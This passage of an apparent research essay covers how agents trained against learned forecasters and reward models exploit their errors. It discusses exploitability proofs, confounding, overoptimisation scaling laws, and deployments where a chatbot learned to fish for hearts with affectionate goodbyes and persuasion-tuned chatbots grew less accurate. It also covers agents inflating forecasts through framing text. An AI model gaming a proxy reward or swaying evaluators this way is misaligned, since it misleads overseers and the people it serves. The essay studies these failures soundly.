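The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order, or all the policies have the same value either under the model or in reality. Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds among policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, as well as among nearly deterministic policies.

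For the proof, suppose that changing some policy slightly in one direction raises J and lowers J′. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction then give two policies whose ranking in reality is the reverse of their ranking under the model. This can be avoided only if J and J′ increase in the same direction at every policy, and the paper shows that their rankings must then be identical.

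Reversals are hard to avoid, even when a forecaster ranks individual plans correctly. Suppose three tutoring plans have true pass rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, and forecasts of 40%, 70% and 80%. The forecasts put the plans in the right order, but an agent can also choose between plans at random. If it always writes the second plan, 60% of pupils pass and the forecast is 70%. If it writes the third plan 60% of the time and the first plan 40% of the time, both the true rate and the forecast are 64%. The mixture has a higher true pass rate than the second plan but a lower forecast, so the forecaster is exploitable.

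This reversal is also harmless. Always writing the third plan is best both in reality and by the forecaster's predictions, so an agent trained all the way to the highest forecast would lose nothing. The theorem proves that reversals exist, but not that training will encounter them or that they would do much harm if it did. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* says small, rare reversals are likely to matter little in practice.

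The definition of model exploitation follows the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022. Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions in one environment rather than two environments with one reward function. Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking by keeping the real environment and constructing a false reward function that rewards whatever π′ does more often than π.

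The conversion doesn't always work the other way. Suppose the reward is the number of worksheets that the agent sets. A false reward that counts something else could be hacked, but no mistake about how pupils learn would change the number of worksheets, so a faulty model of the pupils could not reverse the ranking of any two plans. The theorem covers both a forecaster that goes straight from a plan to a probability of passing, which resembles a false reward, and one that simulates the pupil's year lesson by lesson, which is a world model.

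The results are less clear when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues showed that there is always an imperfect substitute that never reverses the ranking of two policies, apart from a degenerate case that the 2026 paper had to exclude. World models have no such guarantee, but the counterexample is benign because every possible world model ranks its three policies in the same order.

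### How far ahead a simulator can safely look

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also considers only those in which both gaps exceed a tolerance ε. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before it. The effective horizon is then h = 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps. Let δ be the largest error that the simulator makes about the probability of any event at the next step, across all situations and actions. Reversals larger than ε are impossible as long as h is no greater than the safe horizon,

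H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. If the simulator is never wrong by more than one percentage point, δ is 0.01 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. For a safe horizon of 101 steps with the same tolerance, the largest error would have to be a hundred times smaller.

The derivation starts from a known bound. The simulator's estimate of any policy's total reward can be wrong by at most

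B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

If the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, and both the true gap and the simulated gap between them exceed ε, its errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error must then exceed ε, which is impossible if B is no larger than ε. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which equals the tolerance in the example.

The bound can't be improved in general, and the case that reaches it can be restated as a tutoring example. Suppose a pupil earns one point for every week of study and nothing after giving up for good. The first plan carries no risk of the pupil giving up, and the second a 1% risk each week, but the simulator swaps these risks. With a horizon of 11 weeks, the first plan is worth 11 points and the second 10, so following the simulator loses one point. With a horizon of 101 weeks, the plans are worth 101 and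 50.5 points, so the same error of one percentage point in the weekly risk loses half the total.

Actual reversals may be much smaller than the bound allows. In two examples with a ten-step horizon, found by a computer search over random models, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52. The bound therefore gives little indication of the loss to expect in practice.

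This guarantee has a more basic problem when the forecaster is trained on records. δ is the worst error over every situation and action, but records can limit the error only for the situations and actions they cover. The error on a kind of lesson that no pupil has ever had could be close to 1. δ would then be close to 1 too, and the safe horizon would shrink to about 1 + ε, or two steps in the example.

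### Plans that accompany success without causing it

A forecaster can also be wrong about an action that appears in the records thousands of times. A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), predicts the outcome given that an action was observed, while a causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), predicts the outcome of taking the action. The two differ when there is confounding, meaning that the people who chose the recorded actions had reasons that also affect the outcome.

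Suppose a school has used two plans, an extension plan with hard problems and a foundations plan that reteaches the basics. Teachers mostly gave the extension plan to confident pupils and the foundations plan to struggling ones. The records show each pupil's plan and exam result, but not what the teacher thought of the pupil.

| | Extension plan | Foundations plan |
|---|---|---|
| Confident pupils | 340 of 400 passed (85%) | 90 of 100 passed (90%) |
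| Struggling pupils | 40 of 100 passed (40%) | 220 of 400 passed (55%) |
| All pupils in the records | 380 of 500 passed (76%) | 310 of 500 passed (62%) |
| If every pupil followed this plan | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The foundations plan is better for both kinds of pupil. But a forecaster that can't distinguish the two kinds of pupil gives the extension plan 76% and the foundations plan 62%. These conditional forecasts are exactly right, and they would stay right for new pupils as long as teachers kept choosing plans in the same way.

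An agent that maximises these forecasts learns to write an extension plan for every pupil. The pass rate then falls from 69% under the teachers to 62.5%, while the forecaster still predicts 76%. An extension plan was a sign of a confident pupil when teachers chose the plans, and the forecaster still uses it as one even though the agent's choice is unrelated to the pupil.

The missing information would solve the problem here, because separate forecasts for confident and struggling pupils would both favour the foundations plan. A forecaster that reads a pupil's marks and past work may well recover part of what the teacher knew, but it can score well on the records whether or not something important is still missing. If the school had assigned plans by lottery, the conditional and causal forecasts would agree. The agent could still benefit from chance errors, as happened in Bastani and colleagues'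 simulation of randomly placed refugees.

Confounding can also make every action look good. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader with private information who buys shares only when they are about to rise and sells only when they are about to fall, so every purchase and sale in the records makes a profit. A model that learns from the records without the private information will predict a profit whatever it does, although its own choices would succeed only half the time. Similarly, if skilled teachers always chose a plan that suited the pupil, a tutoring forecaster could learn from records in which every plan worked, including plans that would fail with most other pupils.

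Douglas and colleagues produced this effect with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never changed, but the other five were different in each game, and only the expert players in the training data knew them. The model learned that the lock opens once a player has set those five switches, and it still predicted this when it had guessed the settings itself. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, although it found the right code about as rarely as before (17.1% of the time, against 16.3%).

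### A heart drug that improved the predictor

Medicine provides a documented case of acting on a predictor of a long-term outcome. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. According to the review *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals had done so for two decades without experimental evidence. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives, because the extra beats predicted death and the drugs reduced them.

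The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, so by the usual measure the treatment was working. It then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% with the drugs and 95% without.

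A forecaster trained on earlier patients could have correctly predicted that those with fewer extra heartbeats tended to live longer. An agent rewarded with that forecast would have had reason to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) doesn't establish why suppressing them failed to prolong life. The extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, or the drugs may have done harm that outweighed a real benefit from suppressing them. Two-thirds of the deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which doctors had hoped to prevent.

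*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors stretched CAST's result too far by applying it to several heart conditions that the trial had not covered. An overly pessimistic forecast of this kind would deprive an agent's users of a good option, but the agent wouldn't seek out such errors.

### Testing AI on causal questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasters, has begun to examine whether AI can make causal forecasts. Astral Codex Ten uses an election to illustrate how these differ from conditional forecasts. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad. A forecaster could rightly predict a weak economy if the Democrats win, even if voting for them would do the economy no harm.

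The AI systems of about a year earlier seemed not to fully understand conditional questions when the institute tested them. The institute's experts expected gradual progress, and thought that AI was still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters. They also suggested getting from conditional to causal forecasts by asking for a separate forecast under every combination of relevant background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for AI. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can work only if the list includes the conditions that matter, such as the teacher's impression in the tutoring example.

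Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one history happens. If a pupil follows the foundations plan, nobody can see how the same pupil would have done on the extension plan. The institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. A researcher can save a game, change only one thing and let both versions continue.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports the first trials. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later events, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers altered some games by either changing a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They report that all nine models they analysed improved on average when the question took the change into account. The gains were modest, at 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government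 and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

As a check, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with conditional wording but no actual change, and its Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, the score was 0.360, which they take as a sign that the model was responding to more than the wording. But that is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn, so the model apparently reacted to the intervention without predicting its effect well.

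The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations, and the models used are no longer the best available. They had not yet released the matching set of purely conditional questions, which would show how far a model's conditional and causal forecasts differ. Freeciv's computer-controlled players follow fixed rules, so success in the game might not carry over to pupils and teachers.

### Forecasts that assume somebody else's next move

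A forecast for an early step depends on who takes the later steps. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability one half, whatever comes later. Any other sequence loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, only a quarter play two more, so they win 25% of the time. Those who start with a heart win 50% of the time. An agent rewarded with the forecast after its first card would learn to play a heart, and would win half its games. It could have won them all by starting with a diamond and playing two more. The forecast is accurate for the random players, but the agent can choose its later cards differently.

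Douglas and colleagues studied a slightly different agent, one that acts as a predictive model expects a winning player to act. Half the random players start with a diamond and half with a heart, so the share of winners who started with a diamond is

(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

This agent opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. The model predicts the results of a first move as if a typical player from the data would make the later moves, but the agent will make them itself. This mismatch is called predictor-policy incoherence. A larger model or more games by random players would not help, because ⅓ is the correct prediction for those players.

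The problem arises when the forecaster scores single steps, or when a plan leaves later decisions open, as a plan for a year of teaching surely must. It doesn't arise if the agent submits a complete plan and the forecaster can evaluate it as a whole. For example, a forecaster that was shown all three diamonds would predict a certain win.

Suppose a pupil who spends the autumn on the foundations of algebra has a 90% chance of passing if the spring lessons build on those foundations, and a 50% chance if they don't. Only a quarter of past teachers gave spring lessons that did, so the forecast after such an autumn is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%. A pupil who spends the autumn on exam practice has a 70% chance whatever the spring lessons cover. The agent therefore learns to choose exam practice, even if it would have written spring lessons that built on the foundations and given the pupil a 90%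 chance.

The forecaster can also overestimate, and an agent seeks out overestimates. If the teachers who tried the algebra course were specialists, and 90% of them built on it in the spring, the forecast would be 86%. An agent that builds on the course only a quarter of the time would choose it for its high forecast but get the 60% result, which is worse than exam practice.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training on the agent's own successful games removes the problem in the limit, provided the first policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. In the card game, the agent imitates winners, so it always completes the three diamonds once it has started with one. A diamond start then wins twice as often as a heart start, so each round of training doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9.

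They also tried this on noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. They first trained a model on all 255,168 possible games and had it play as a winner would. When it went first, its average score was 0.71, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. Two rounds of further training on 10,000 of its own games raised the score to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, which is consistent with the theorem, since the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the limit.

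A computer can play 10,000 games of noughts and crosses very quickly, but in tutoring each round would take a year. If the odds of choosing the better autumn course doubled each round, as in the card game, an agent that began by choosing it one time in three would need four more years to choose it eight times in nine.

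## How far a learned reward can be optimised before results get worse

A forecaster's chance errors and blind spots both do more damage the harder an agent optimises. But the agent usually improves for a while, because plans with higher forecasts still tend to be better. Developers would like to know how long this improvement lasts and how it depends on the amount of data used to train the forecaster.

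The most careful measurements come from chatbots, where the learned reward predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimised agent gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new examples, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of the intended goal. Testing a tutoring agent on new pupils would therefore not expose the problem if the same forecaster scored the results.

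### A large model in place of people

Researchers need to measure the gold reward to see it fall, but paying people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It marked the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team used these labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

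They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

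With both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward over the starting policy closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β.

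Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gain peaks at α²/(4β) = 1, when d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 answers. At 9 nats the gain falls to 0.75, the same as at 1 nat, and at 16 nats it is zero. With a proxy that has half the β, the gain would not peak until 16 nats, where it would be 2. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

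The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fit at up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had chosen it after seeing all the data. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues give much the same explanation in their 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

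β fell smoothly as proxies got larger, so larger proxies tolerated more optimisation. More data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times did not raise the gold reward, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. If forecasters behave in the same way, training longer on the same exam results can't make up for having too few.

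In this experiment, the gold reward of a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a model with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not appear to exploit the proxy faster. It also gained less from optimisation. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and the researchers thought both models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could, and today's agents are far more capable.

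Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method can't be assumed to hold for the other. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, although the team suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

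### How the limit depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Allowing the policy to move further than about ln M nats therefore brings no more improvement, because the data can't support it.

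The theory behind this is a simple selection problem. Every possible answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each answer is suitable with probability p. The starting policy chooses among the suitable answers without knowing anything about their rewards. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Its average gain Δ then satisfies

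Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof deals with the budget and the data separately. For the budget, it uses a general inequality about two policies. The average of any quantity g under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under the starting policy. Let g be t times the reward's distance above its mean, for some positive number t. Rewards are normal under the starting policy, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and

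tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among these 2pM or so answers. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and this limit grows very slowly with N. With 1,000 draws the actual average is only 3.24σ, compared with the 2.51σ used earlier for 100.

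A policy can come close to this limit. Take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which produces a complete ranking. For a new prompt, draw about e^K of the suitable ranked answers at random and choose the highest. When both the data and the budget are large, the gain approaches

σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}).

Log √(2M) is half of log(2M), so when p is 1 this is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. If some labels are wrong, ranking the answers by their share of wins gives the same growth, though showing that growth may take more data.

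Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with ln(pM), since a smaller budget would miss possible gains and a larger one would risk overoptimisation. But in their theory, further optimisation can't lower the average true reward, because their proxy, like the shrunk forecasts described earlier, matches the true value on average. The gain levels off instead, and the true reward would fall only if the proxy had worse errors. The theory can therefore be used to estimate where optimisation stops helping, but how much harm follows depends on the forecaster.

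### How well the law fits

The experiment repeated the 2022 design with larger models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they used each proxy to select the best of n answers for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

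For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The gain therefore clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data. The exact form is less certain, because a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from √(ln M) for this proxy. With error-free labels, √(ln M) fit better than ln M for the two larger proxies.

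The law still fit after two changes to the experiment. In one, the team drew the labels at random in a way that made close comparisons unreliable. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones, but the law still accounted for about 95% to 96% of the variation. In the other, the team replaced best-of-n with a rule that reweights all the answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, and the results hardly changed.

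The tests did not reach the budget that the law recommends for the largest dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, ln M is 12.6, but choosing among 8,192 answers uses only 8.0 nats, and no reweighting of those answers can use more than 9.0. The team also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two up to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a wider range of topics, and 300,000 comparisons about a handful of topics might have helped much less.

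The experiment also differs from the proof in that the test prompts were new, so the proxies had never seen comparisons of the answers they had to choose among. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in that case. The proxies gained because they generalised from one prompt to another, which the theory represents only roughly, through p. The good fit is best regarded as an observed pattern that the theory makes plausible. The fit doesn't seem to depend on exactly normally distributed rewards, since the gold rewards leaned towards low values on all four prompts the team examined.

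### From comparisons to exam results

A tutoring forecaster might have 3,000 resolved outcomes to learn from. If each outcome counts as one comparison and p is 1, meaning that every recorded plan would suit every pupil, the data support a budget of ln 3,000 ≈ 8.0 nats, compared with 12.6 for 300,000 labels. The attainable gain is proportional to the square root of the budget, and √(8.0/12.6) ≈ 0.80, so a developer with a hundredth of the data would lose only about a fifth of the gain.

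With best-of-n sampling, a budget of ln M nats allows a choice among about 2.7 times as many plans as there are labels, where M is the number of labels. With 3,000 outcomes, that means picking the best of about 8,200 plans for each pupil. This seems like a lot of optimisation for so little data, and there are several reasons to doubt that a forecaster could support it.

Assuming p = 1 is generous. If only one in a hundred recorded plans would suit a given pupil, the budgets shrink considerably.

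| Labels (M) | Share of plans that suit the pupil (p) | Budget ln(pM), in nats | Upper limit on the gain, √(2 ln(pM)), in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 300,000 | 0.01 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

When p is 0.01, cutting the number of labels from 300,000 to 3,000 reduces the gain by about a third. The law also has unspecified constants. When p is 1, the ranking method's achievable gain stops growing at ln√(2M), which is only 4.3 nats for M = 3,000 labels. A cautious developer might start from that figure.

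The loss of a fifth also assumes that the gain is proportional to √(ln M). The experimental fits had the form a + b√(ln M), where a need not be zero. If the fitted line reached zero gain at 100 comparisons, 3,000 comparisons would deliver about half the gain of 300,000. If it reached zero at 2,000, where useful learning began in the 2022 experiment, 3,000 would deliver less than a tenth.

The biggest difficulty is that an exam result is not a comparison. A comparison by a gold model tells the proxy which of two answers is better. A single exam result tells the forecaster that one pupil passed or failed on one plan, which is only weak evidence about the plan. Suppose 70% of pupils would pass under one plan and 60% under another, and consider one pupil on each. The chance that they get the same result is

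0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

The better plan passes while the worse one fails with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. So 3,000 results make 1,500 pairs, of which about 690 separate the two plans, and 39% of those favour the worse plan. That error rate is higher than in the experiment with unreliable labels, and the 2022 proxies learned almost nothing from that many comparisons. This conversion somewhat undervalues the outcomes, because two passes are also evidence that both plans are decent. But it suggests that 3,000 outcomes are worth well under 3,000 comparisons.

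The theorem limits the real gain but not how far the forecast can exceed it. If the forecaster's errors are heavy-tailed, an agent may reach very high forecasts within a small KL budget with almost no real gain.

### What may not carry over to forecasters

The shape of the curves should carry over to a learned forecaster, because it doesn't depend on what the reward model predicts. Optimising against a forecaster with blind spots should also produce quick early gains and a later decline, with extra data helping only slowly. The position of the peak may not carry over.

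In both experiments, the proxy learned from answers written by language models like the one it later judged, but a tutoring forecaster learns from plans written by teachers. The agent's plans may differ from the teachers' even before the agent is trained. The KL divergence does not measure this difference, because it measures only how far the agent has moved from its own starting policy, so a forecaster could be unreliable even at a divergence of zero. The teachers also had reasons for choosing their plans, so the records may be confounded, whereas the gold models scored only the text they were given.

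Old records are also a problem because the syllabus and the pupils change, whereas a gold model's scores stay the same. Suppose a group of schools collects 3,000 results a year. Pooling ten years of records raises ln M from 8.0 to 10.3 and the attainable gain by about 13%, if the law holds and nothing has changed. If the exam has changed much, the old records could easily do more harm than that. Because the gain grows slowly with more data, there is a reason to prefer recent results to a larger collection of old ones.

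The theory assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about the rewards. But a forecaster built on a language model has already learned a great deal about teaching from text before it is trained on any exam results, so it may be able to rule out a plan of 20 past papers without any records of such a plan. This could raise the attainable gain above the law's limit, by an amount that can't be calculated from M.

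The most important practical difference is that both teams used the gold reward to find the peak, while a tutoring developer sees only forecasts, which keep rising after it. A partial substitute is to split the data and train two reward models, one to supply the reward and the other to check it. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues did this with people's preferences between chatbot answers. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores no longer carried over to the second's.

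A check like this can reveal errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it can miss errors caused by gaps that both halves share. If no pupil in either half did more than ten past papers, both forecasters may extrapolate the same trend to 20 papers and predict a 90% pass rate. The checking forecaster's predictions would then keep rising with the first's long after real results had begun to fall.

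### Agents trained on predictions and then tested

Some developers have trained systems on predicted real-world outcomes and then measured the actual outcomes. These tests come closest to direct evidence, though in most of them the delay before measurement was short.

AdLlama, the model that raised click-through rates on Facebook by 6.7%, learned from a weak reward model. Jiang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their text. On new pairs, it identified the more successful text only about 57% of the time. A version that predicted each text's click-through rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

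Jiang and colleagues also saw overoptimisation. Training reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the agent. They then measured real clicks, which rose from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views (p = 0.03). Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, so they may have filtered out some of the remaining bad ones. A teacher would probably find it harder to spot an inflated forecast for a reasonable-looking plan than to spot a repetitive ad.

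In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would mark a chatbot's reply with a heart, and used its predictions to reward the chatbot. Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The team tested the model on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on its predictions. Across these versions, the correlation between the model's average prediction and the actual rate of hearts was 0.95.

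They then added the prediction to the chatbot's existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, hearts, the outcome being forecast, rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the prediction and by 28% with three times that weight. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and heavy optimisation could produce replies that kept ending with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they close a friendly conversation, so the chatbot had learned an easy way to prompt one.

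Han and colleagues chose hearts partly as a sign of long-term satisfaction. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. That association comes from conversations in which nobody was trying to attract hearts, and an affectionate goodbye may not bring a user back. They did not train on retention, and they caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

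In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations to forecast how far a reply would shift someone's opinion on a political issue. At each turn, a chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one forecast to shift opinion most. Choosing the best of 12 applies about 1.6 nats of optimisation per turn, or about 11 over a typical conversation of seven turns.

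The researchers asked participants for their opinions before and after the conversation, so they measured the outcome itself. With open models, choosing replies by forecast moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points. With leading commercial models, the extra effect averaged only 0.6 points, and in one of the two experiments there was none. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models write more consistent replies, so the options differ less. In the theory above, this would be a smaller σ. The training and prompting methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The forecaster predicted only persuasion, so the chatbot lost no reward for a false claim that persuaded people.

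The longest delay is in a study of podcasts. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system at the streaming service Spotify that recommends shows a user has never tried. For each show, a forecaster learned from people who had discovered it more than 60 days earlier. It predicts how many days a new listener will come back over roughly the next two months. The system then recommends the show with the highest value of

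(chance that the user tries it now) × (1 + predicted days of return).

In the first trial, each user received one recommendation, either from the new system or from one that maximised only the chance of an immediate listen. Among users for whom the choice of system could make a difference, fewer people tried the recommended show with the new system, but total listening to it over the next 60 days was 81% higher. The forecasts were also almost perfectly calibrated for the shows that the system had chosen. Calibration did not hold for the chosen options in the simulated refugee placements described earlier, where calibrated models predicted gains that didn't exist.

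A second, nine-week trial with tens of thousands of eligible shows raised overall podcast listening in the eighth week by 1.7%, so the new habits did not just replace old ones. The team measured the delayed outcome that its forecaster predicted, although listening is not the same as satisfaction.

The podcast system had advantages that an agent writing free text lacks. It chose among existing shows, so it could not invent a new kind of show that the forecaster happened to overrate. The typical show in the first trial had about 7,000 past discoveries. Editors had picked between 3 and 74 shows for each country, so the KL divergence between any policy and a uniform random choice could not exceed ln 74 ≈ 4.3 nats.

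Maystre and colleagues also reduced outcome noise by forecasting only how much a user would listen to the recommended show. A user's total listening depends on so many other things that one recommendation barely affects it. In their tests, the narrower forecast and the separate model of immediate listening together cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. A tutoring developer could similarly forecast marks only on the topics that a plan covers, at the risk of ignoring harm to other topics. Other recommenders also use forecasts this way. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), for example, combines predictions of short-term behaviour to improve long-term satisfaction.

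For research ideas, the true outcome has not yet been measured. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The version used as a reward was correct for 77.3% of test pairs and 80.9% of pairs published after its training period. A language model with 30 billion parameters was then trained using the judge's choices as the reward. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of the same model before this training, and by majority vote chose the trained model's idea 81.5% of the time.

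Those votes are a second proxy, and they may have little to do with citations. When the researchers in the same study used a judge with no citation training as the reward, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. The citation data added 8.5 points, so most of the model's advantage over an even 50% came from producing ideas that score well with language models in general. Actual citations can't be measured, because nobody has carried out the ideas and there are no papers to cite.

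## Forecasts influenced by what the agent says

An agent that writes its plans in free text also writes much of what the forecaster reads about them. It can raise a forecast by improving the plan or by making the same plan sound more promising. Suppose d is what the plan has the pupil do, and w is the surrounding text, such as an explanation of why the plan should work. If w doesn't affect the pupil's chance of passing, the true pass rate is V(d), but the forecast is f(d, w). Training then moves the agent towards whichever w produces the highest forecast.

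Suppose some teachers in the records noted that their school had already used a plan successfully. 75% of pupils passed under those plans, compared with 60% under the others, so the forecaster learns to add 15 percentage points when a plan includes such a note. The agent can learn to put the note in every plan. The note then carries no information, but the frozen forecaster still adds the 15 points.

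People who rate an agent's work are open to the same influence, because they often have to forecast too. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how human evaluators judge an unfinished course of action by imagining how it will probably continue. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences, usually collects ratings during or just after a conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such ratings reward immediate approval rather than how well an answer works once somebody acts on it. Ratings based on expected consequences are called foresight feedback, and ratings given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences are called hindsight feedback.

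### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this difference a formal definition. A person talks to an AI system, which leaves them in a state of mind z, and then acts in a world whose true state s they know only in part. Let EU(s, z) be the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the person would go on to collect on average if the world were in state s. Then

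foresight value = the average of EU(s, z) when s follows the person's own beliefs, b(s | z), and

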